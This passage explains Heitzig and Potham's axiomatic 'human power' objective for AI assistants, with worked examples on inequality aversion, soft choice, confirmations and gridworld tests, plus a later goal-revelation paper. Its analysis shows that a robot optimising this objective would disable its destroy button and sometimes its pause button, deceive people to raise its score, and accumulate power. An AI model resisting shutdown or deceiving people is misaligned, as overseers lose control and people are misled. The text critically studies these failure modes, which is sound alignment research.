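Here the axioms determine the form of the power measure. If all goals count alike, and a goal that a person is equally capable of reaching in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher, power must depend on a sum with one term per goal. Heitzig and Potham also require a preference for reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes ranks above a choice between two coin tosses. Each term must then grow faster than the capability. If delaying every goal equally never changes the ranking, each term must be the capability raised to an exponent $\zeta$ above 1. Power is the logarithm of the sum because a person's power in two unrelated situations is required to add up.

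Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can choose reliably among eight rooms then has 3 bits, as with ordinary empowerment. In the lift with scrambled labels, which also gives 3 bits of ordinary empowerment, the sum is $8 \times (1/8)^2 = 1/8$ and the passenger's power is −3 bits. (The full definition also counts the passenger's present situation as a goal already attained, which keeps the total from falling below zero.)

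### Several people

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. A person with little power contributes a large term to the sum, and a person with enormous power contributes almost nothing.

In the two-person version of the eight-room example, each person has 2 bits without the extra key. With it, one person has 3 bits and the other has 0. With $\xi = 1$, leaving things alone scores $-\log_2(1/4 + 1/4) = 1$ and giving the key scores $-\log_2(1/8 + 1) \approx -0.17$, so the robot leaves things alone.

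Maximizing the plain sum of bits also protects the second person here, but not when the key would help three people. In that case $P$ falls from 0 to −0.46, so a robot that maximizes $P$ still leaves things alone. If the key would help seven people, however, $P$ rises slightly and the robot shuts the eighth person in. With $\xi = 2$, the key would have to help 21 people before the robot did this.

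The form of $P$ rests on a more contestable set of axioms. One requires that adding an all-powerful person change nothing, which makes the measure focus on disempowerment. Another requires either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one be an improvement, or that some losses be too large for any gain to someone else to offset. Together with axioms like those for individual power, these imply that $P$ has exponential terms.

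The objective strongly protects a person's last binary choice. If at most $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people have 1 bit each, no gain to them can justify reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. With $\xi = 1$, this protects a person against the interests of one other person, and protecting them against eight billion would require a $\xi$ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

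### Time, chance and who counts

The robot's long-term score adds up the future and averages over what might happen:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

The parameter $\eta$ penalises variation in power over time, $\rho$ penalises uncertainty, and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. Suppose one person could have 2 bits on each of two days, or 4 bits on the first and none on the second. With $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, the sum inside the brackets is 0.5 for the steady option and 1.06 for the other, and a smaller sum is better. At this stage the axioms permit a robot to be averse to such variation, indifferent to it or attracted to it. Heitzig and Potham chose aversion.

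A serious side effect of these formulas is that a smaller population or a shorter future can improve the score, because every person and every moment adds to a total that the robot tries to keep small. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each give a score of 1, and adding a third person with 2 bits lowers it to 0.42. A robot that counted newborns would have a reason to discourage births, and one that stopped counting people once they died would have a reason to let people die.

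The total also depends on how the model treats the time after a person dies. One person with 2 bits at every step gives a total of 25 when $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and the other parameters are 1. If the person died after the first step and the model ended there, the total would be about 1.2, which the robot would prefer. If the model kept counting the dead person at 0 bits, the total would be about 99. A SMiRL agent's preference about being switched off depended on a similar detail. Heitzig and Potham avoid the population problem in their proofs by holding the set of people fixed. In very large settings, they expect difficulties with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human.

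### Choosing softly

The robot chooses each action with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term score it expects after that action and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it favours high scores. It therefore doesn't always take the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and fully maximising it could push those aspects to terrible values.

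In the original eight-room example, with one person, a single decision and $\beta_r = 5$, the robot gives the person a key 97% of the time and leaves things alone 3% of the time. It takes the master key about once in 34,000 decisions and locks everything equally often. Softness therefore protects against errors in the measure, but it also makes the robot occasionally do things that the measure correctly rates as bad. In the two-person example, the robot would shut in the bystander about once in 59 decisions.

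### Menus, labels and confirmations

A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops earlier, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In their model, the best number of options is

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1},$$

where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks what they want. Suppose someone offered two options picks the right one 90% of the time, and each further wrong option is as tempting as the first. With $\zeta = 2$, the robot would offer them eight. They would then choose correctly only 56% of the time but have 1.34 bits of power, compared with 0.70 bits for two options and none for 64.

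The robot also has a reason to make binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will react. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and has two buttons to press. If the robot commits to a task for each button and labels them, a fully rational person has 1 bit. If it just does task A, they have 0 bits. If it secretly decides what each button does, the person has to guess and has −1 bit. For similar reasons, the robot would tend to follow social norms, such as driving on the expected side of the road.

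Confirmation is a further safeguard against mistakes. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and makes the same proportion of mistakes when confirming. The robot decides in advance how many times in a row, $k$, the person must indicate the same task before it acts. If the person contradicts themselves, they start again. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the chance of getting the right task, discounted for delay, is 0.891 for $k = 1$, 0.964 for $k = 2$ and 0.958 for $k = 3$. The robot therefore chooses two rounds in all, an order and one confirmation. The share of wrong tasks it carries out falls from 10% to about 1.2%. (The 2025 calculation gave three rounds because it didn't discount the first attempt.)

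This example depends largely on the robot's commitment to obey. Once the person has confirmed the order, carrying it out ends their choice and leaves them with 0 bits, whereas asking again would leave them with about 0.9. The robot here looks only one step ahead, so without a commitment it would have a reason to keep asking. This is the old problem of preserving people's power by preventing them from using it. Heitzig and Potham answer that a robot that never obeyed would give people no power in the first place, but that answer works only if the robot can bind itself before it has to obey.

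### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it until the person presses again and one that destroys it. The person can attain more goals with the robot's help than without it. For most parameter values, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently.

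In the paper's numerical example, the person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one more goal, having the robot paused. The robot permits pausing if it expects to be paused less than about one step in 11. The same equations imply that the robot would leave the destroy button working only if it expected the person to press the button less than about once in 1,200 steps.

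The tolerance for pausing shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more useful. The table applies the paper's formula to robots that provide increasing numbers of the person's 100 goals, with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\xi\eta = 1$.

| Goals the person can attain while the robot is paused | The robot permits pausing if it expects to be paused less than |
|---|---|
| 90 | 9% of the time |
| 50 | 1% of the time |
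| 10 | 0.12% of the time |

So an AI that doubled what someone could do would disable its pause button if it expected them to use it more than about 1% of the time. People are most likely to want to pause an AI often when they think something has gone wrong. If the AI wrongly believes it is helping, this objective gives it a reason to stop them from pausing it.

The objective has this weakness because it counts control over the AI as only one or two goals among a hundred. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose instead that the AI's overriding aim should be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Keeping its off switch working would then be part of the AI's purpose, no matter how much other help those people would lose by using it. But everyone else would depend on those people's decisions.

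The robot would also restrict what people can do to themselves. The 2025 paper considers a pill that puts someone into a permanent coma, in which their only attainable goal is staying alive. If the person could otherwise attain 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only when it puts the chance of them taking it at each step below about one in a million. Like Cannell's proposal, this objective would override even a terminally ill person's considered decision.

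### A key, a door and a robot that steps aside

The 2025 paper tests the objective in one small gridworld. A locked door stands between a simulated person and the green square they want to reach, and only the robot can pick up the key and unlock the door. The robot has no information about the green square and treats every open square as a possible goal. The test uses $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 1.1$, and $\beta_r$ rises to 5 during training.

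The robot first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, then learned its own policy. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. Moving aside is the most encouraging part, because the robots in Yang and colleagues' experiments sometimes stood on a bystander's destination. The experiment shows that a simple learning method can produce helpful behaviour with this objective. But it hardly tests whether the objective restrains power-seeking, because there was no bystander and the robot had nothing to gain by keeping the key.

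### Power the robot gains by accident

The objective has no term for the robot's own power, but Heitzig and Potham show that the robot could gain a great deal of power without seeking it. In an example from the 2025 paper, the robot opens a series of boxes. Each contains labeled switches that control different parts of the world, but people can read fewer than half of the labels. The robot hands over the readable switches and moves on to the next box. It keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would only delay it.

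If each box holds ten switches and people can read four, then after 100 boxes the person controls 400 parts of the world and the robot controls 600. The robot leaves its own switches alone as long as using them would waste time, but it flips them if it has to in order to open the next box. The boxes represent research, where an AI that shares all its findings may still be the only one able to use most of them.

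If some switches could destroy the world, softness would be dangerous, because a robot that chooses partly at random might flip one by mistake. A robot that allows for its own mistakes would stop opening boxes once the risk outweighed the benefit. The 2025 paper therefore suggests that the robot plan as if it were more error-prone than it is, and then act more carefully than it planned.

Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether an AI's growing power is a problem if people's power grows too. By their measure it isn't, but the measure depends on the AI's predictions of its own behaviour. Those predictions are what people would most want to check as the gap between the AI's power and their own widened.

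### Useful false beliefs

The robot may also have a reason to deceive people. In another example from the 2025 paper, two people each decide whether to give way or push ahead. The table gives each person's chance of reaching their goal.

| | Second person gives way | Second person pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First person gives way | 3/4 and 3/4 | 1/3 and 1 |
| First person pushes ahead | 1 and 1/3 | 1/6 and 1/6 |

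If each person has correct beliefs about the other, one pushes ahead and the other gives way. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this gives a score of −3.3. If the robot can make each believe that the other is about to push ahead, both give way and the score rises to −1.8, so the robot prefers to deceive them.

The two people together score higher on the measure, and Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts. That penalty would discourage the lie in the example, but a false belief about something else, such as the weather or the robot itself, would need a separate one.

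Heitzig and Potham warn that training could also give the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, especially of how people behave. If the robot overestimated how well people understood its instructions, it would also overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

### What people's behaviour reveals about their goals

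In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig compared goal-attainment power with ordinary empowerment in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They connect the two through goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. If someone is equally likely to want to go to any of eight rooms, watching them walk straight to the one they want reveals 3 bits, while watching them reveals nothing if they are locked in.

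For a person with $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which can be attained together, the paper proves that

$$B \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{influence used} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}.$$

The influence used is the information that the person's actual actions carry to what happens. It can't exceed empowerment, which is the most that any behaviour could carry, and it can't be less than goal revelation, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. The lower limit $B$ comes from goal-attainment power. If people nearly always get what they are after, an observer can guess their goal from the result. When $I_h$ is between 0 and $\log_2 N$,

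$$B = \frac{2^{I_h}}{N}\,I_h + \Big(1 - \frac{2^{I_h}}{N}\Big)\log_2\frac{N - 2^{I_h}}{N-1}.$$

Suppose a person in a corridor may want any one of eight rooms but can enter only four. If they want one of the other four, they stay in the corridor. If each move takes one step and delay doesn't matter, their goal-attainment power is 2 bits and $B$ is 0.60. Goal revelation and the influence used are both 2 bits, and empowerment is 2.32 bits because the person can end up in any of five places. If they could enter all eight rooms, $B$ would rise to 3 bits, the most that anyone could learn about their goal.

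High goal-attainment power ensures high revelation and high empowerment, but high empowerment ensures neither of the others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example in which a robot can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first lets the person flip one of seven switches at each step, but the switches affect nothing they care about. The second lets them enter any of the four rooms they might want to be in.

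| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None of 4 |
| Four rooms | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | All 4 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switches because eight possible moves at each of three steps give 512 different histories. Adding switches or steps can strengthen this preference without limit.

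Goal revelation has a different flaw. Suppose someone has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the one they choose 90% of the time and fails otherwise. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires so that each button is connected to the other goal, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons, they never get what they want. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much from the results. Goal-attainment power does change, with $B$ falling from 0.53 bits to 0.

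The three measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, but the state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in only 57.8% of environments. The setup made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and no wires had been swapped.

The paper proposes a second lower limit on revelation, which people could estimate for a real system from records of use. The estimate requires only how often people achieve their intended goal and how many possible goals each episode achieves on average. With eight possible goals and one achieved per episode, a success rate of 90% guarantees at least 2.25 bits, and a rate of 50% guarantees at least 0.60. A steady fall could warn that people are gradually losing power. But someone would have to record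 what people were trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system on this number, because that would corrupt it as a measurement.

They don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. Goal-attainment power has its own weakness because it depends on a list of possible goals. It ranks the room interface above the switches only because no switch setting is on the list. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal, so that no separate list is needed. But every setting of a light dimmer would then count as a goal, and the problem with ordinary empowerment would return. Someone therefore has to decide which differences in the world matter to people, though this is a much smaller task than specifying what each person wants. A robot that could influence the list might also add goals that are easy to satisfy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues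 study this kind of gaming in a companion manuscript.

### How far the objective limits the AI's own power

Side-effect penalties restrict changes in what the agent itself can do, whereas Heitzig and Potham's objective restricts the agent's power only where it reduces people's power. This is enough to stop the eight-room robot from taking the master key and shutting the person in. But the robot still has no preference between giving the person their own key and keeping the master key to open doors on request.

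As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot assume that it might break down permanently at any step. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, they recommend an assumed rate above 1% per step. Suppose the rate is 2%, and a breakdown would leave the person stuck in room 1. With the other parameters at 1, the total that the robot is designed to keep small is about 71 if it holds the key and 12.5 if the person has their own. With $\beta_r = 5$, the robot is several thousand times as likely to give the person a key. With an assumed rate of one in 10,000, it would be only about 1.4 times as likely. Designers therefore have to impose the higher rate, because a robot that assumed it was reliable would give little weight to the harm of people depending on it.

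This remedy doesn't address the switches that people can't read, since nobody loses anything when the robot holding them breaks down. For that case, Heitzig and Potham suggest also assuming that the robot might become corrupted and start minimising people's power. Everything it had gathered would then count as a danger to people. This part of the proposal bears most directly on an AI's own power, but they only outline it, and the gridworld robot was trained without it.

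They also mention using the measure as a limit on some other goal. The robot would assist a particular person, but could take an action only if it expected people's combined power to stay at or above its present level in the long run. The robot would then have no reason to gather resources on humanity's behalf beyond what its task required. Under the 2% assumption, the limit would also prevent it from holding the only key, because the total of 71 is well above the limit of 25 set by the present situation.

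The limit uses people's present power as its baseline, so it would apply even to losses that the robot didn't cause. If an earthquake were cutting off roads and electricity, every available action, including doing nothing, might break the limit. Heitzig and Potham note that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy. Designers would have to specify what the robot does in that case, and telling it to stop would be safe only if nobody was relying on the robot.
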